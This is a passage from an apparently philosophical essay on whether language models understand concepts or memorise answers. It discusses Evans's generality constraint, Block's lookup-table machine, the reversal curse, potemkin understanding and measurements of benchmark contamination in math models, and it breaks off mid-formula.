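- For each inference, someone could understand the word without accepting that inference.
- Someone could understand the word without accepting any inferences at all.

Williamson's cases support the claim that no particular ability is required to understand a word, but not the claim that a speaker could understand it with none. Peter reasons from his theory of "every" to his odd verdict, and he uses "every" competently along the way. Williamson himself thinks of understanding as taking part in a shared practice, with a range of skills that can make up for one another. A speaker must therefore still be able to do enough of what competent speakers do with a word. Burge's arthritis patient has this minimal competence. Mrs. T, who couldn't say whether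 an assassinated man was dead, had lost it, and a pupil who knows only "B" never had it.

There is no precise threshold for having a concept, so one wrong answer can't show that a person or a model lacks it.

### New thoughts from old parts

Gareth Evans proposed a test that doesn't mention inference. According to his Generality Constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), a person who can think that a is F must also be able to think:

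- that a is G, for every property G of which the person has a concept
- that b is F, for every object b the person can think about

A pupil who thinks that muscle is not a connective tissue must also be able to think the same of blood, and to think that muscle is heavy, though he needn't believe either. The letter "B" doesn't meet this requirement because it has no parts to recombine. A memorized sentence has parts, but a pupil who learned it like a line of a song in a foreign language may not be able to use them separately.

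Some philosophers think the constraint is too strict. Peter Carruthers has argued that honeybees plausibly have concepts even though they can combine them only in limited ways. A greater difficulty for testing models is that recombining words is easy. A few lines of code can attach any predicate to any name, and nobody would credit the program with thoughts. Evans was writing about thoughts, so an observer has to establish that a system's sentences express thoughts before treating fluent recombination as evidence that it has the concepts.

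Models recombine words well. Researchers test this with artificial datasets in which, for instance, a word appears only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind language models, were nearly perfect when familiar words appeared in familiar structures but failed almost completely when the structure was new, such as a deeper nesting of phrases. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the test format, and the models improved markedly once researchers removed those quirks.

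### A hundred sentences or twenty words

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans had already described a better way to tell memorized sentences from understood ones. He imagines a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a names Ida and F means "is bald", then Fa means that Ida is bald.

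One speaker has memorized the meaning of each of the hundred sentences separately. Another knows the meanings of the twenty words and the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing its name stands for. Both will give the right meaning for any sentence, so quizzing them won't reveal a difference. Evans looked instead at how each would learn and lose the language.

Suppose a teacher explains only the sentences that contain a and those that contain F. There are ten of each, and Fa belongs to both groups, so the teacher explains 19 sentences in all. The word learner has now met every predicate in a sentence about Ida and every name in a sentence about baldness, and can work out the other 81 sentences alone, while the sentence memorizer still has to be taught each of them.

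If an injury destroys the word learner's knowledge of the name a, he loses the ten sentences about Ida and no others. If it also destroys his knowledge of F, he loses 19 sentences in all. The memorizer could forget Fa and keep Ga, because nothing connects his ten sentences about Ida. Similarly, if a turns out to be the name of Ida's sister, the word learner has to make only one correction, while the memorizer has to make ten.

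A memorized benchmark answer looks like one item on the list that Evans's memorizer has learned, except that Evans's memorizer knows what each sentence means and the pupil with the key does not. A tourist may have learned from a phrasebook that "Wo ist der Bahnhof?" asks where the station is, without knowing which word means "station". He still understands the question, because he has the concept of a station from his own language. So learning a string without its structure doesn't prove that someone fails to grasp what it says. The structure must also be missing from the thought the string expresses, if there is one.

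### Common causes inside the system

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a condition on a system's internal workings. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) quotes his 1990 version. When several input-output pairs share a pattern, Davies asks whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If there is, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. In the word learner, one mechanism for the name a would take part in understanding all ten sentences about Ida, whereas the memorizer would use a separate mechanism for each.

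Davies's notion of tacit knowledge lies between merely behaving in line with a rule and having the rule written down internally. It requires that a system's inputs and outputs have meanings, that its processing be causally systematic relative to patterns in those meanings, and that inputs alike in meaning share some property that causes the same mechanism to process them. Budding illustrates this with a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network is causally systematic if one mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording, but not if it has stored each sentence and its completion separately, even if its answers are just as good.

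Davies thought that neural networks would fail this requirement. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so no shared property steers the processing. Budding replies that an exact match isn't needed. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and it may be enough that similar inputs are represented close together and so go through the same processing.

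Budding cites a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed a small part of the model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. In one example, the edited model put the tower in Berlin and described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach it. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the edit should have affected only the sentence they targeted.

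Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or spread too far. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the place where the original method had located the fact, so the experiment may not have found the common factor.

A model that uses one mechanism for every wording of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" does not store each sentence separately, but it may still store each fact separately. Evans's memorizer could recognise ten paraphrases of Fa and still have nothing that linked Fa to Ga. To show structure at the level of words, an experimenter would need to find an edit to how the model processes "is located in" that affected every sentence about where things are.

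Meeting Davies's conditions wouldn't make a state a belief, either. Evans compared a rat that avoids food that once made it ill with a man who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, while the man's belief can lead him to throw the food away, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, depending on his other beliefs and desires. Tacit knowledge of a language is more like the rat's state, since it is used only for speaking and understanding. Budding recognises that tacit knowledge may lack the conceptual content and wide use typical of belief, and leaves open whether models have anything stronger.

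### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A person who can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme can usually write a poem that follows it, even if the poem is bad. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

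They use such cases to question what exam results show about models. No exam can cover every use of a concept, so examiners choose a few questions that people get right only if they understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Let f(x) be 1 if someone counts x as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct verdicts. A keystone S then has the following property for every way f in which people actually interpret the concept:

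if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A few keystone questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model can answer the keystone questions correctly and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

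They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example and later judged whether it was one. The table gives the error rate after a correct definition. Its last column shows how often the model's judgment conflicted with what it had set out to produce.

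| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude-3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

(The published figures for classification and self-disagreement are twice as high, because the researchers scaled them so that 1 means guessing.)

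Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the errors partly to incoherence, meaning a model has conflicting notions of the same concept. This explanation fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, whose answers rarely conflicted with each other even though it got half of the edits wrong. R1's mistakes look more like a consistent misunderstanding, or like trouble with the editing task.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Both points are fair. The post also halves all the error rates to undo the scaling, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification error rates. The labels are also a concern, because competent judges could disagree about how to label some of the examples for the psychological biases, which were 40 texts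 from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

If people also recite definitions they can't use, the keystone theory has a serious problem, but a correct definition is also weaker evidence that anyone grasps the concept. Definitions are among the most frequently repeated sentences in a model's training text, so a model may produce one as a memorized answer. A model that classifies about three in four examples correctly plausibly has some competence with the concept, but its definition may not have come from that competence. Williamson's Peter also departs from normal usage at one point, but he can explain why, and his other judgments fit the explanation. GPT-4o's non-rhyming line fits neither its definition nor its later verdict.

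The seven models are now several generations old. A newer study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), examines a related gap in how models reason about what characters in stories know and think. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4 percent of the time but was right only 27.5 percent of the time when it had to apply this to the character's behaviour or judge that behaviour. Changing how the models worked through the question recovered part of the loss. Where that worked, the model already had the competence but hadn't used it in its original answer. The gap also depends on the test. On a second benchmark it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better on the applied questions.

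### Facts that run one way

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. A model could name a celebrity's parent, for example, but not the celebrity when given the parent. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always give a valid inference. "Every vixen is a fox" doesn't imply "every fox is a vixen". A fair test uses the proper inverse, such as "child of" for "mother of".

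By Evans's standard, a model with the reversal curse looks like a sentence memorizer, because someone who understands the words learns "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director is Daphne Barrington" together. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models easily reverse facts given in the prompt, so they can handle the relation, and the trouble lies in how training stores the fact. People have a milder form of this trouble. A student who has practised vocabulary only from German to English may be stuck when asked for the German word, but we wouldn't conclude that the student doesn't know what a translation is.

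Models still showed the reversal curse in 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts. Many of these appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relation was reversible, and the rest appeared only forwards. After ordinary next-token training, the models' accuracy at reversing the forward-only facts was close to zero. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the weights needed for a reversed answer stay at zero when the model is trained only on forward facts.

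Two other training methods helped. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them. The other shows the model a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. On invented celebrities, reversal accuracy rose to 86.4 percent with the first method and 45.0 percent with the second, though the two methods used different models. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell back to zero, so the models had to be trained to produce that name.

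The researchers then checked whether the successful models stored one fact that worked in both directions. If so, the internal activity for the two directions should have been closely related, but it was far apart. They also subtracted the activity for the reversed fact from the activity for the forward one, and trained a simple classifier to tell this difference from the difference between two separate facts. For the model trained on copies with gaps, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact's own reversal from an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as two entries, although they can't exclude a more complicated link. So a model can pass the reversal test by memorizing the reversed fact as a second item.

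Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models reversed more of their stored facts after being trained to reason, but still fewer than when the facts were in the prompt. A model that has thought of a candidate name can check it by recalling the matching description, which is the direction it was trained in. The student of German might similarly try out words until one translates back correctly.

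### Who presented what to whom

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, tested facts with more parts. They had models invent 500 facts, such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake", and worded each in ten ways. They trained ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to complete these sentences. They then asked the models who played which role, for instance by having them fill in the name of the director who had pitched the idea to Helen and Blake. They call the ability to match people to roles "scenario cognition".

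After five passes through the sentences, the models completed 76 to 87 percent word for word, but they answered 10 to 24 percent of the role questions exactly. Part of the gap came from the unfamiliar format. When Ma and colleagues added 30 percent of the role questions to the training, scores on the rest rose to 16 to 31 percent.

The models had surely learned from their earlier training that directors are people who direct films, but they didn't use this when recalling Paxton. The later training may have made that especially hard. It split each sentence at the first verb, giving the model "Film director Paxton presented" as the prompt and the rest as the text to produce. A model trained this way normally learns to produce only the second part, so it would never have practised producing "Paxton" from this sentence. Ma and colleagues argue that reversed order can't explain the failure, since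 the ten versions had no fixed order. Given what Coda-Forno and colleagues found, it would be useful to have separate scores for names the models had and hadn't practised producing.

Ma and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the models' internal activity whether a role and a name belonged together, and the probes did badly. Their main probe could hardly have done well. It was linear, so it gave each pair a score of the form

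score = u(role) + v(name) + b

and accepted the pair if the score was above zero. Suppose it accepts director with Paxton and producer with Helen, and rejects the two swapped pairs. The two accepted scores then add up to more than zero and the two rejected scores don't. But both sums contain exactly the same terms, so they must be equal. No probe of this kind can get all four pairs right, however clearly the model represents who did what. Ma and colleagues report that more flexible probes supported their conclusion, which is better evidence, and the wrong answers to the role questions don't depend on probes at all.

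### Which mechanism gave the answer

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to ask whether models as a class understand. A single model contains many mechanisms, from verbatim recall upwards, and the useful question is which of them handles a particular task. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding is having an internal feature that unites the many ways in which something can appear.
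- State-of-the-world understanding is linking such features into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of changes.
- Principled understanding is having a compact mechanism that generates many facts, like the general method that the small network eventually acquired for clock arithmetic.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different descriptions, languages and even pictures, and responded most strongly only to that bridge. When they raised the activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. So the feature affects the model's output rather than merely accompanying it. Beckmann and Queloz take this to be a working counterpart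 of a human concept. The feature responds to a much wider range of things than Brandom's parrot does, but responding to many descriptions of a bridge is still not the same as knowing what follows from something being a bridge.

A model could have a feature like this for the appeal to ignorance, one that responds to the fallacy in newspaper columns and courtroom speeches, and still answer the leaked test item without using it. Researchers could test this by suppressing the feature, imitating the injury in Evans's example, and seeing which answers disappear together. If the model can no longer name the fallacy in a new newspaper column but still outputs "A" for the leaked item, that "A" didn't depend on the concept. If both answers disappear, the concept probably contributed to both. However, the leaked question describes the fallacy, so the model might need the feature just to recognise the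 question before reciting its letter.

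## Lookup tables and copied text

If suppressing the concept didn't change the model's leaked answer, "A", that answer would still be right, and an examiner might not care how the model reached it. Behaviourists hold a similar view of minds in general, that whether a system thinks depends only on what it does or would do. The philosopher Ned Block replied with an imaginary machine that looks up its answers, as the pupil does with his stolen key, but from a vastly larger list.

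### A machine that looks up its side of a conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block replaces their verdict with a definition under which a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

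He then describes a machine that meets the definition. People can type only a finite number of different strings in an hour. A team of programmers with unlimited time could therefore list every hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the list and uses it as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
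3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on for the rest of the hour.

The machine's replies are all sensible, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

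Block supports this with the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by repeating each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds this out will stop treating Jones's games as evidence of intelligence. Block says the same of a person who knows only English and has memorized a stock of replies in Chinese.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because matching strings is such elementary processing, not because its answers are copied. He adds in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would involve, but he allows that Martians who thought by very different means from ours could still be intelligent.

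### How big the table would have to be

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. The vocabulary of a language model gives a convenient way to see why. With 50,000 tokens, the number of different strings 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would cover one string in a hundred trillion. Most of the strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help for long. If only 100 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10⁴⁰ prompts of this length, and 10⁸⁰ ways for a judge to type two of them in a row.

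Block considers the objection himself. He starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, restricts the judge mostly to 10,000 common words and still gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn.

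Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. McDermott cites an answer by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who deny that Turing was defining thought. On their reading, Turing claimed only that any machine that does well in the test in the actual world thinks, so a machine that can't actually exist is not a counterexample.

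Both replies can be right because they concern different claims. Block's machine counts against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence, since a real system that converses sensibly about anything for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about language models. Models memorize some sequences word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity for memorization is limited.

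### Whether the machine might have beliefs after all

McDermott thinks Block dismisses the machine too quickly. Programmers often make software faster by working out results in advance and storing them. Suppose someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind well enough to have mental states. Automatic rules for transforming programs could in principle turn it into a table of replies without anyone having to think them up. McDermott thinks this table would be an optimized version of the program, and that we should grant it whatever mental states we granted the original.

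This is a good reason not to judge the machine by the simple routine that searches the table. It is harder to say whether optimization preserves mental states. A printed table of logarithms gives the same answers as the calculations that produced it, but it doesn't calculate. Block could say that any thinking happened in the original program and that the table only stores the results. McDermott concludes only that we can't rule out that the machine is intelligent.

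Some theories of belief would go further and accept that it believes things. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, points out that on behaviourist and interpretationist theories, even an object made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted just like a person who believed it. (Schwitzgebel's own theory also counts conscious experience, so a system with none would be at best a borderline believer.)

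Interpretationists do not attribute beliefs to everything that talks. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) list three criteria for attributing beliefs: the attribution should give accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words, fails by these standards because treating it as a lookup table predicts its conversation, including its blunders, better than attributing beliefs to it does.

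Block's machine seems to be a different case. Its table would predict every reply, but nobody could consult 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha's opinions, however, could make a fair guess at what the machine would type next, so an interpretationist has some reason to say that it shares her opinions. Those who find this absurd could borrow the term "quasi-beliefs", which Chalmers applies to language models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines quasi-belief just as interpretationists define belief, but doesn't offer the definition as a theory of belief.

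### A table with 500 entries

An answer key is a much smaller lookup table than one covering all conversations. A choice among four letters takes two bits, so the answers to 500 questions fit in 125 bytes. Storing the questions too, at about 100 tokens each and two bytes per token, brings the total to roughly 100 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A limit on memorization that rules out the table of all conversations therefore doesn't rule out an answer key.

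The impossibility reply works for open conversation, where the judge can ask things that no table covers, but it does not apply to a benchmark whose questions have leaked. A fixed test contains only the 500 questions in the stolen key, so we would expect a perfect score from a table as well as from an expert.

The small table pays for its size as soon as the prompts change. Schwitzgebel offers behavioural conditions for what he calls belief*, which is belief without any commitment about consciousness. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that p if it:

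- consistently outputs p, or something with similar content, when asked about p
- often does so when p bears on another topic
- rarely denies p or professes ignorance of it
- combines p with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to what it outputs next
- keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence against p

An answer key that lists "B" for the anatomy item gives the right answer to one question in one wording. It has no entry for "Is muscle a connective tissue?" or for anything that follows from the answer. Its output never contradicts the fact that muscle is a different kind of tissue, but only because it has no entry on the subject.

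One could enlarge the table to cover all 24 orders of the options, which takes 12,000 entries and is still easy. If 20 words in each question each have one synonym, every question has 2²⁰, or about a million, wordings, and the table grows to 12.6 billion entries. It would still contain no answers to follow-up questions. A test-taker who understands the questions can handle the new wordings without learning any more anatomy. The strength of a good score as evidence against lookup therefore depends less on the score than on how many different prompts the system could have faced.

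*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that even his machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This is debatable for a machine whose every reply is sensible. It is plainly true for the 500-entry table, so a behaviourist can agree with Block that the table understands nothing.

Block would care how a right answer came about because he thinks the processing matters in itself, whereas a behaviourist would care only because it is evidence of how well the system will answer when the question is reworded.

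### What a copied sentence says

Even if a lookup table believes nothing, its outputs may still mean something. A photocopy of a biology textbook can contain the meaningful sentence "Muscle is not a connective tissue," although the photocopier has no beliefs about muscle. Lederman and Mahowald use this comparison to develop what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do.

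They distinguish two ways for a particular inscription to have meaning. An author's words have basic meaning because someone with beliefs and intentions produced them directly. A copy has derivative meaning, inherited through a suitable causal link to the original. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a page containing the name "Shakespeare" blows into a faulty photocopier and triggers it, the name on the copies still refers to the poet.

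A very simple language model would work in much the same way. Suppose it chooses each word by looking at the previous 1,000 words and sampling from whatever followed them in its training text. A passage that long will normally have occurred only once, so the model copies the text that followed it, and its sentences mean what the originals meant. The same should hold when a modern model reproduces a memorized sentence.

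At the other extreme, a model might draw single words at random from its training text. Very rarely, it would output "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would keep its meaning but that the sentence as a whole would have no meaning, because the words came together by chance. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

Most of what modern models write is new, but it isn't a random jumble. To explain how new sentences could inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words come from human texts, and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. They suggest that language models do something similar with intelligibility,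 where a string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

A copied letter is a little more complicated than a copied sentence because its meaning depends on the order of the options. The examiner who put "B" in the key for the anatomy item meant that muscle is the right answer. If a model outputs "B" because that letter followed the question in its training text, the letter plausibly inherits this meaning. But reordering the options can make "B" false without changing its history, just as a photocopied note that reads "Back in five minutes" can become false when someone tapes it to a different door. The history of "B" can explain why it is an answer at all, but which answer it is depends on the test the model is taking.

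### Names with no history

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that copying can explain everything models write. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, played a critical role in the Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the model really invented it for him, no text in the training data uses it that way, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier text. In their second, stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

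Perhaps human intentions supply the reference at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions might fix the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer. |
| The model's makers, much as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to stand for temperatures | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything. |
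| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could generate the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer. |
| The reader | A frog might evolve to croak only before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word. |

Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising of these, though it needs more work. The problem disappears if models have intentions, because GPT-4 could have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, as a person would. They therefore take new names as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists favour. They also have some sympathy for the opposite response, keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the new names refer to anyone.

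Either way, the argument gives no reason to think a memorized answer expresses belief. It supports attributing intentions to a model only where copying can't explain what the model's words mean, and copying fully explains what the words of a memorized answer mean.

### The case that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that most of what models write lacks even inherited meaning. In their view, a speaker's intentions help determine what words mean on a given occasion, and models have no such intentions.

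Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin the case for their first premise with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about the equipment, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. What she meant by "bat" evidently depended on her and not on the most convenient interpretation. They extend the point to all words, since any string could mean different things in different possible languages. On their view, it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke as she did, even if she never consciously decided what "bat" would mean.

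For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that models break text into tokens that often don't match meaningful words, and that training rewards only predicting tokens. If models intend anything, they intend to predict the next token. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. This can be a good way to learn things, just as someone could learn something true from a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand.

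Their case rests partly on the claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word means the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the first step. Later layers take account of the preceding words, so a model can distinguish the two senses when the context does. But distinguishing two senses is not the same as intending one of them, so the second premise could still be true.

The first premise is also open to challenge. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as others do, and Millière and Buckner describe two ways of doing without that intention. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, since developers build models to reproduce patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition alone can pass on a word's reference, and cites cases of people who refer to things involuntarily.

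Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the copier preserved it. The best reply to them about memorized answers is that a model that reproduces one of her sentences word for word seems to preserve its meaning equally well.

One possible objection is that models respond only to statistical patterns. The thought experiment behind it involves a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks in both communities, and its copies would still have a different meaning in each. If a photocopy can have meaning even though the machine doesn't respond to meaning, a memorized sentence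 should be able to as well. The objection is stronger for new sentences, because there is no original whose meaning the model could preserve.

Suppose a model reproduces "Muscle is not a connective tissue" from a textbook only because those words followed the same prompt in training. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the output encodes a true proposition. The anatomist who wrote the textbook presumably believed it and expressed that belief by writing it down. But she did not write the model's output, which would be the same if she had since changed her mind. If the model doesn't believe the proposition, or does but would have produced the sentence even if it didn't believe it, the output doesn't express anyone's belief.

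## What happens when a model recalls a leaked answer

The clearest sign that a model has copied an answer from its training text is that it can give the answer before seeing the whole question. Wu and colleagues, who reprint the problem about 2²⁴, tested for this on all 500 problems in MATH-500. They cut each problem off after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its text, had several models continue it, and checked whether the continuation matched the missing words exactly and whether it contained the right answer.

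Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B filled in the rest of the original problem, wrote out a solution and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, continued the same words with a different problem about divisors.

Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model with extra training in mathematics, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. The Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0 and 2.0 percent on LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the model.

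The comparison with Llama's answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the same settings, Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6 percent of the complete problems, so it could hardly have done well on partial ones. A version tuned to follow instructions solved 43.6 percent of the complete problems and 15.0 percent when given only the first 60 percent of the text, perhaps because the end of some problems adds little. LiveMathBench is also much harder for the Qwen model than MATH-500 is. The rates of exact completion are better evidence, since continuing a text word for word takes little mathematical skill.

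Wu and colleagues' results on the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, allow a fairer comparison. The 2024 problems came out before the Qwen model, the 2025 problems came out after it, and the model solved a similar share of each. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly, from first 60% | Right answer, full problem | Right answer, first 60% | Right answer, first 40% |
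|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

On the 2025 problems, the model solved 5 of 30 when given the full text and none when given only 60 percent of it. On the 2024 problems, it got 4 of 30 right both with the full text and with less than half of it. These numbers are small, but it is hard to see how the model could answer the 2024 problems with most of the text missing unless it remembered something about them.

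What the model remembered is less clear. It may have recalled only the rest of a problem's wording and then solved the problem afresh, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 72.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given them in full. In that case, if the problems it could complete were no easier for it than the others, it should have got about 0.546 × 0.722, or 39 percent, right from the first 60 percent of the text, and perhaps a few more that it completed in slightly different words. It actually got 53.6 percent right, which suggests that it had often stored the answer too, though the most widely circulated problems may also be easier.

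The model usually wrote a coherent series of steps, and sometimes valid Python code that was never run, before stating the result. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training text included the problems together with worked solutions. If so, the model could recite the steps as well as the answer, so coherent steps are not enough to show that a model worked the answer out.

A correct answer isn't evidence that the model recited it, because the same model can calculate. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps, which nobody could have leaked. The Qwen models did well on the short problems and gradually worse as the steps increased, as one would expect from a system that calculates and sometimes makes mistakes.

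### Where recall starts inside the network

Developers often improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen's scores on MATH-500 rose even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues confirmed this but found that random rewards did not reliably improve scores on the newly generated arithmetic problems.

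They trace the effect to a rule that limits how far training can move the probability p of a token. With a typical setting, the limits are

0.8 × p and 1.2 × p

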